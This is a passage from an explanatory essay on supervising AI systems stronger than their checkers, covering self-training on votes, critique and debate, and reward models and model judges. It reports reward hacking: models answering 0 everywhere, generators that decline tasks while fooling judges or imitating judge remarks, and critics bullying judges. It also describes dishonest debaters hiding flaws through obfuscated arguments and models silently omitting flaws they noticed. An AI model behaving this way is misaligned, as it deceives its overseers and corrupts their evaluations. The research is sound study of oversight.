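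In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a related method that rewards a model for being confident. They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

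Training on votes can produce better results than the votes themselves, which this account rules out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to a result from the *TTRL* experiments on 500 competition problems. Training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2%, and the model's single answers after training were more accurate than the vote had been before it.

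Wilson and colleagues attribute this to training in large batches, where many problems adjust the same parameters at once. A problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong vote on one problem has little effect. Right votes tend to push the parameters in a common direction, towards sound reasoning, while wrong votes push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In one batch, the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

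To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues took rewards based on the true answers and corrupted some of them. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of training unchanged. Reversing the same share by a common rule, so that long right answers lost their reward and short wrong ones gained it, destroyed that direction. Whether the errors have something in common therefore matters much more than how many there are. This adds to the voting calculation, because a model can use what it gets right on some problems to correct itself on others. Training on true answers still gave better results.

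Shared errors do appear if training goes on long enough. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model on its own majority votes, using three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training, and on two of the sets it matched a model trained on correct answers. But on the largest set, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward shot up. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer whatever the question.

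This is reward hacking. The model is rewarded when its answers agree, and it can make sure they do by giving the same answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

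*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why this happens with many problems but not with few. A skill that helps with one problem is reinforced only by that problem, but a general preference for answering 0 is reinforced by all of them. The shared parameters that spread sound reasoning across problems can therefore spread a bad habit too. He and colleagues tried five methods of this kind with a wide range of settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

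Some newer methods make agreement on a wrong answer less likely. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement between answers to a question and answers to a rephrased version of it, and its accuracy stayed stable where ordinary voting collapsed. A model that answered 0 to everything would still pass this check. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three small models from different companies, which are less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistakes. The models answered in turn, and the last one saw the other answers before giving the answer that guided the training. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems.

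Shafayat and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them begins to fall. This preserves the gains, but it means accepting the regress claim, because the chain of checks now ends in an answer key that someone outside the model had to supply.

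## Critique and debate: a weak judge helped by stronger models

No answer key exists for work beyond human experts, so somebody has to judge it, and the judge may be far less capable than the generator, the model that did the work. Critique and debate are ways to help such a judge by having other models, about as capable as the generator, argue about the work.

### An easier question

As in the example of the lawyer and the long contract, a judge given a critique can check whether one particular point is a flaw, which is easier than checking whether the whole work is free of flaws.

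Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders, and the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned a video game. Anyone can confirm this by reading the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

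In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries of texts that were new to them. The half who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than the others in about the same time.

The extra flaws could have been false alarms that people accepted too easily. To rule this out, Saunders and colleagues included summaries in which a human writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers considered about the same share of objections valid in both groups (71% and 73%). So the critiques did help people find real flaws, though people still missed more than half of the hidden ones. The task was also within people's ability, since it takes a person ten minutes at most.

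Saunders and colleagues raised the redundancy claim themselves and answered that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it. Consistent with this, larger models in their study wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own summaries.

### Flaws that a model notices but does not name

A critique helps only if the critic mentions the flaw. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared what a model can detect with what it can explain. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same text, and the user wants the better one. There are three ways to choose:

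- **G (generator):** take either summary at random.
- **D (discriminator):** have the model estimate how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and take the one with the lower estimate.
- **C (critique):** have the model criticise each summary, ask a person how serious each criticism is, and take the summary with the less serious one.

If each letter stands for the average quality of the chosen summaries, the gaps are

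$$\text{GD} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD} = D - C$$

Suppose 50% of the summaries a user chooses are flawless when the user picks at random, 60% when the user relies on the model's estimates, and 55% when the user relies on its critiques. GD, the generation-verification gap of a model that checks its own work, is then 10 points. GC, which measures how much a person gains from the critiques, is 5 points. CD is also 5 points, and it is the worrying gap because it measures how much of the model's ability to detect flaws never reaches the person.

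GD and GC were positive on every task that the models could do at all. CD was positive for summaries and for a version of the SAT logic task, and negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. CD on summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so there was no sign that more capable models would explain everything they detect.

Some of that gap may be harmless. A model might learn that flawed summaries tend to be written in a certain style, and mark a summary down for that style without noticing any particular flaw. But the measurement is also biased in favour of critiques, because a person discards the bad ones and nobody corrects the model's estimates, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

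Current reasoning models also leave out flaws they have noticed. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven of them requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, its final answer did not mention it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the models often still reached the right answer without noting the mistake in writing. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied these silent corrections. Strengthening or weakening it changed how well the models detected errors.

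Silent correction doesn't harm a user who only wants the right answer, but a judge who relies on critiques needs the critic to name the error. Neither of these experiments asked the models to list flaws, so the models may have been able to name them but lacked the incentive that debate is meant to provide.

### Debate and the limits of checking

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two models. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

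"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never has to list everything that matters about either place, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection it can find.

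To see how far this could take a weak judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program H that can only do quick computations, in the sense used to define P. What H can settle then depends on what it receives:

| What the judge receives | Condition for "yes" | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) | P |
| The question and a proposed proof x | there is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
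| A proof x and a reply y | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | a class that contains NP |
| A debate whose length may grow with the question | there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes perfect play in the board game Go, provided the number of turns is limited. A novice can't tell whether a strong player's move is good, but can count the score after two equally strong players finish the game from there.

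Debate is a stronger reply to the objection than P ≠ NP, which concerns only answers that the checker can recognise. In a debate about a Go move, two strong debaters can lead the judge to the right verdict even though the judge can't recognise the right answer and no short proof would help, which means the judge doesn't meet R1 either.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. A further requirement is that lying be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments must test whether this holds in each setting. In their simple first experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won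 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An example from Irving and colleagues shows how a debate can settle a question far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a million.

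The rules require Alice to say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. She says 41,538 are in the lower half, which is true, and 36,961 are in the upper half, which is one too many. The judge checks only that the two figures add up to her total. Bob then disputes the count for the upper half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. She can choose where to put the extra prime, but she can't get rid of it, because her figures always have to add up. After 20 rounds the dispute is about one number, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not. The judge tests the number, finds that it isn't prime, and rules against Alice.

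Twenty rounds are enough because each one halves the range. If the question were about all numbers up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301 numbers, 1,000 rounds would reduce the dispute to a single number.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might go in code review. One model, the writer, makes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version in a moment without reading the rest of the change.

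How much of such an exchange does the judge have to read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this in bits, meaning single zeros or ones. They describe a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final result is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads Bob's number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with s gates, this takes at most

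$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which is about 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

The paper then proves that every problem a debate can settle needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. It estimates around 20 bits for a million-bit input, which is a little optimistic because the theorem leaves a constant factor open. If the judge's original checking procedure took n³ gates for an input of n bits, the formula would give about 63 bits, which is still tiny compared with the computation.

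Even so few bits could be hard for a person to judge, since one statement in a human debate can take years of training to assess. The rest of the work falls to Alice, who has to write out the whole computation, and Bob, who has to find the gate where it goes wrong. The proof assumes that both have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest opponent couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

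In the standard example, a number x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice lies and says that x is prime. To support this, she splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, because a fast test shows that x is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and to say which claim is false he would have to find a factor, which is far too slow for numbers of this size.

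Bob can only guess which range contains a factor, and Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ones. The range he chose probably contained no factor, in which case all her new claims are true. For a 617-digit number, the chance that such guesses would end at a factor is below 1 in 10^600. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she only needs to know that Bob can't find them.

In the dispute about counting primes, Bob could always name the false half because the theory allowed him to count the primes in any range. Here he has the right verdict but no critique to support it. This is an extreme case of the CD gap, because both models correctly classify the argument as wrong but neither can show a judge why.

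The judge can't simply side with a debater who says that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an argument that is entirely correct. When the argument is flawed, almost every step is still right, so the judge can't tell it from a correct one without checking an enormous number of steps.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the prime number example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about their physics debates about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and these looked no different from honest ones.

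They also describe a general strategy. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After ten such claims, about five will be false on average, and the debater can use them to defend almost anything.

One solution is for Alice to write out the complete argument in steps the judge can follow, so that Bob has no hidden steps to search for. In code review, she would document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was appealing because it was supposed to make writing all this out unnecessary, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why doing so often won't be possible. Even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person can follow may be far too long for the AI to write.

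### Estimating where the flaw might be

In the paper that describes the code-review debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, which they call prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

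Return to the ten ranges, and suppose that exactly one contains a factor. Bob gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice would like to show that he is badly wrong, but the only claim he is badly wrong about is the false one, and she can't find it. Suppose, to simplify the actual rules, that she wins or loses points according to the size of his error. She picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 10 points, and one time out of ten she loses 90. Over ten debates she expects

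$$9 \times 10 - 1 \times 90 = 0$$

so the obfuscated argument earns her nothing. The difficulty of locating the flaw now counts against the person who made the argument.

The main theorem says that, against any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't exploit on average, and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. The extra cost depends heavily on how many claims she makes at a time. With q claims per round, it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The rules therefore have to limit her to a few. (An earlier preprint contained an error in this theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

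An honest Alice can win too, but only if she can answer every question that comes up when she splits her claim. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts can't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. If each supporting study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most four times that, or 20%. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, is much less stable. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail, if there is always exactly one wrong step.

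When Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even if it is correct. The protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones, which is the right trade-off for safety. But the rejected answers may include many mathematical proofs, and programs that fail if one line is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require a Lean proof for mathematical claims and reserve debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

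The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him, and that may take many debates. If each conclusion can be four times as uncertain as its parts, and the argument has ten levels, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4^10 debates, or about a million.

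### Five pairs of models

Experiments with current models have mostly tested much shorter debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write a solution to a problem and argue for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions with only the first model arguing, a setup called consultancy.

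The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule for changing coloured grids. Both sets had answer keys, so the researchers could score the judges. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Debaters (solve rate alone) | Judge (solve rate alone) | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy |
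|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. Giving the judge simpler instructions halved the gain for the largest Qwen model to 7.3 points.

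Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case against R2. It solved only 15 of the 120 puzzles by itself, but with a critic's help it became much better at telling which of a stronger model's solutions were right. The three judges that improved also approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail or a part of a grid that didn't fit the rule.

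The size of the generation-verification gap did not predict where debate would help. All the debaters were better at judging solutions than at producing them, including the two that made no difference to their judges. Debate helped in the pairs where the debater classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution. In the two pairs where debate failed, the debater was no better at this than the judge.

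Elasky and colleagues also found that the judges differed in how they reached correct verdicts. In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own checking at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised what the critic had said instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, and both problems were present in the same two, the experiment can't show which matters more.

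Further rounds of argument added little. Judges that saw only the opening statements agreed with judges that also saw the replies 94% to 99% of the time. So the useful part of these debates was a single critique, probably because a judge could directly check one objection to a short program or a small grid. In theory, debates need many rounds when the dispute is too big to check directly.

In the successful pairs, though, each judge's score with a critic's help came within 3 points of the critic's own. A user who cared only about accuracy could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdicts, so the redundancy claim applies here to the judge. A separate judge is worth having if users have better reason to trust it than to trust the critic. But the critics gave their own opinions and were not told to deceive, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge would catch a dishonest one.

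### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did have one side argue for a falsehood. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or only paid for exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

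The study analysed 507 human decisions across five experiments. In the experiment where a single person judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rise is encouraging, but random guessing could account for more than half of it. People chose between two statements, so a group that began at 41.3% would have risen to 50% by guessing. Consultancy is not a good control for this because that group happened to start at about 50%. Other results make it more likely that people did learn something from debates. In an experiment on group discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and before the discussion, though this increase was not statistically significant. Across both experiments, people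 who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time.

The results for model judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from debate, which is meant for judges who don't know them.

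Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false belief. Among these, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret, because a judge that kept the false belief may only have been following its instructions.

When panels of model judges discussed a debate, shared errors mattered. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. (The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain some of the difference.)

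Irving and colleagues had warned that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. That may be why these debates helped less than the ones about puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash could check the critic's claims against the grid, but someone reading two confident paragraphs about aviation policy in the 1970s has no comparable way to check them.

### What the judge must do alone

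The judge has to decide the last point of a debate without help, but this can take little knowledge of the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who disagree about a proof thousands of pages long and narrow the dispute to whether one line follows from three others. The lines mention "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints", but a person can check the inference without knowing what those terms mean.

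Other last points are much harder to judge. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, honest arguments had dozens of steps, and the two sides could end up disagreeing about whether a step was nearly certain or only 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The difference matters in a long argument because a conclusion that depends on 30 independent steps has a 74% chance of being right when each step is 99% likely, but a 29% chance when each is 96% likely.

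The judge also has to see whether a point supports the conclusion, because an argument can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the debaters argue about which answer the statements support, but somebody has to judge that argument too. The judge also has to accept that one refuted point can lose the debate, even when the losing side's other points are more moving.

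Irving and colleagues think that once a judge is good enough, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability. They leave open whether people are good enough judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that can correct it. They suggest remedies such as training judges, taking a majority vote among them, or finding out which questions they judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

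The judge doesn't need to be able to do the original task, so the redundancy claim fails if the judge can reliably decide the last point in dispute. The regress claim is harder to dismiss, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the dispute towards a point the judge gets wrong. More rounds of debate won't fix that, since the same judge still decides the outcome.

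## Reward models and model judges: when the generator is trained to please its checker

In most of the debates described so far, the judge's verdict did not change the models. Developers can also train a generator on such verdicts, or on a reward model's scores, to make high-scoring answers more likely. They often do this on tasks that have no answer key.

The redundancy claim doesn't account for the reward model's role in training, which is to guide a search it could not carry out alone. A typical reward model can't write an answer, and using it to find one by scoring random guesses would take far too long. In training, the generator supplies the guesses, and the scores change which guesses it makes next. Training stores the result of this search in the generator's parameters, so the generator's users don't need the reward model afterwards.

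### How a rare mistake becomes the usual answer

What remains of the objection is that the search can also lead to the checker's mistakes. Suppose a generator's answers are of three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Share that the checker approves |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% |
| Ordinary mistake | 39.9% | 30% |
| One rare kind of mistake | 0.1% | 100% |

Suppose also that each round of training gives the generator's answers the same mix as the answers that the checker approved in the round before. After n rounds, the three shares are in the proportions

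$$0.6 \times 0.9^{n} \;:\; 0.399 \times 0.3^{n} \;:\; 0.001 \times 1^{n}$$

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that the checker approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 90.1% |
| 40 | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| 60 | 51.9% | 94.8% |
| 80 | 11.6% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 99.8% |

The first five rounds show why developers train this way. Filtering the original answers once would raise accuracy to 82%, but five rounds of training with the same mediocre checker raise it to 99.4%. After that, the rare mistake displaces the right answers. The checker always approves the mistake but approves only 90% of right answers, so each round makes the mistake about 11% more common relative to right answers. The calculation doesn't assume that the generator intends to deceive anyone.

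A developer who tested the checker before training would have found that it approved about 30% of wrong answers. A test on 200 of the generator's answers would have had an 82% chance of including no example of the rare mistake. By the end of training, nearly all of the generator's answers are wrong, and the checker approves nearly all of them. Without an answer key, the developer sees only the approval rate, which rises throughout.

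If the checker approved every right answer, the rare mistake would never become more common than right answers in this example. But on a hard question, the generator may make that mistake more often than it finds the right answer, and training would then favour the mistake from the start.

Optimisation can also exploit faults in the software around a checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The second model replaced the instructions with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, the software filled in a 3 every time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement. Random errors in a measurement tend to cancel out, but Wahi argues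 that optimising for a better score selects the errors that improve it.

### How far a scorer can take a generator

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this rise and fall by treating one reward model's scores as the true scores and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As the generator was trained against a smaller model, its true score first rose and then declined. The rise was roughly proportional to the square root of K, a measure of how far training had moved the generator from its starting point.

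Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the data behind the reward model. In their simplified theory, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit.

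Suppose p is 1%. With 300,000 comparisons the limit on improvement is 4.17σ, and with three million it is 4.69σ, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 12%. Collecting more ratings is therefore an expensive way to escape reward hacking. The theory is too pessimistic about real reward models, because it treats the quality of every answer as independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But the square root of the logarithm also fitted experiments well. In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the truth, and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from it.

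### Testing a judge before training

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this agreement is a poor guide to what happens in training. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as correct and trained smaller judges to match them. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

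Every judge that scored without reasoning first led to reward hacking. The generators earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason first (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet generators trained with the reasoning judge kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Another version of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often (85.1) but had not learned from that model's reasoning, and it led to reward hacking.

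The first reasoning judge only appeared to succeed. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the generators, they found that it had learned to decline the user's request and add text that made this look like the correct response. The model used as the standard of truth was fooled, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred the generator's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This is the regress claim in practice, since the researchers had checked their judges against a better judge with the same weakness, and the final check was people reading the outputs.

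Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school word problems without writing out its reasoning, judge its own answers, and train on the ones it approved. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Models from two other companies that took no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. Requiring all three judges to approve an answer still let through 65% of the wrong ones, up from 44% before training.

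Zhou points out that a judge's approval rate can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the generator's error rate. At 20% accuracy, the difference can be at most 80 points, and it was measured at 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the difference reached only 8.6 points. Judges are therefore easiest to exploit on tasks the generator mostly gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want training to help.

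The judge still approved 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when made to write down its own answer before using the generator's. The same judge could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned, so the redundancy claim was true here, and the judge could have done the work far better than the generator. On programming problems, writing a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

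### A weaker judge with a critic

Google DeepMind tested a remedy for judges that can't simply do the work themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. They had an answer key but, except in one comparison, used it only for measurement.

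They compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge only.** The judge reads the generator's solution and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the reward r is the share of favourable verdicts.
- **Judge and critic.** The generator's model also plays a critic, which comments on the solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is 1 − r, so it gains whatever the generator loses.
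- **True answers.** The generator earns a reward when its final answer matches the answer key.

The table gives the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems kept out of training, with the judge's own accuracy for comparison.

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Generator trained with the judge only | 72.6% |
| Generator trained with the judge and a critic | 74.7% |
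| Generator trained on true answers | 77.3% |

All three trained generators did better than the judge. The generator had started slightly below the judge's level, so the early gains could be those of a pupil catching up with its teacher. But a judge that solved two thirds of the problems also trained a generator to solve nearly three quarters, which contradicts R3. The critic closed about 45% of the distance between the judge alone and the true answers:

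$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

More importantly, after the peak, the reward of the generator trained with only the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was right. The generator had learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them when it was 60% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

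Developers could therefore count on the 72.6% only if they had an answer key to show them when to stop training. A weaker checker can train a better generator until the generator learns to exploit the checker's errors, and without the key nobody knows when that happens. A method that holds its peak is thus much more useful than one that reaches it briefly.

Slower training may explain some of the stability, since it would probably delay reward hacking even without a critic. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters with a learning rate a quarter as large and used only half of each batch to train the generator to solve problems. The results also come from only three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers.

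Kenton and colleagues also found a reason why a few exploitable mistakes can do so much damage. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the generator trained on true answers lost more of its reward on new problems than the one trained on the judge's verdicts. They concluded that learning to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The habit of answering 0 to every question spread for a similar reason.

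### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also learned to please the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over.

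Even short critiques often relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. One version of the critic's instructions told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. The word limit also has a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about a dishonest critic. After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer from the debate, so they see the critic as a lawyer whose job is to attack the solution as hard as possible. But they worry that the word limit may have excluded useful criticisms. They also suspect that strong enough optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

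Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, but with easier mathematics problems and an open Qwen model as both generator and critic. The generator's accuracy rose, but the judge's verdicts got worse because the critic learned to condemn solutions whether or not they were right. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first called the solution correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues think their own experiment is more realistic because their generator still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. Both experiments show that a critic will exploit the judge if it can.

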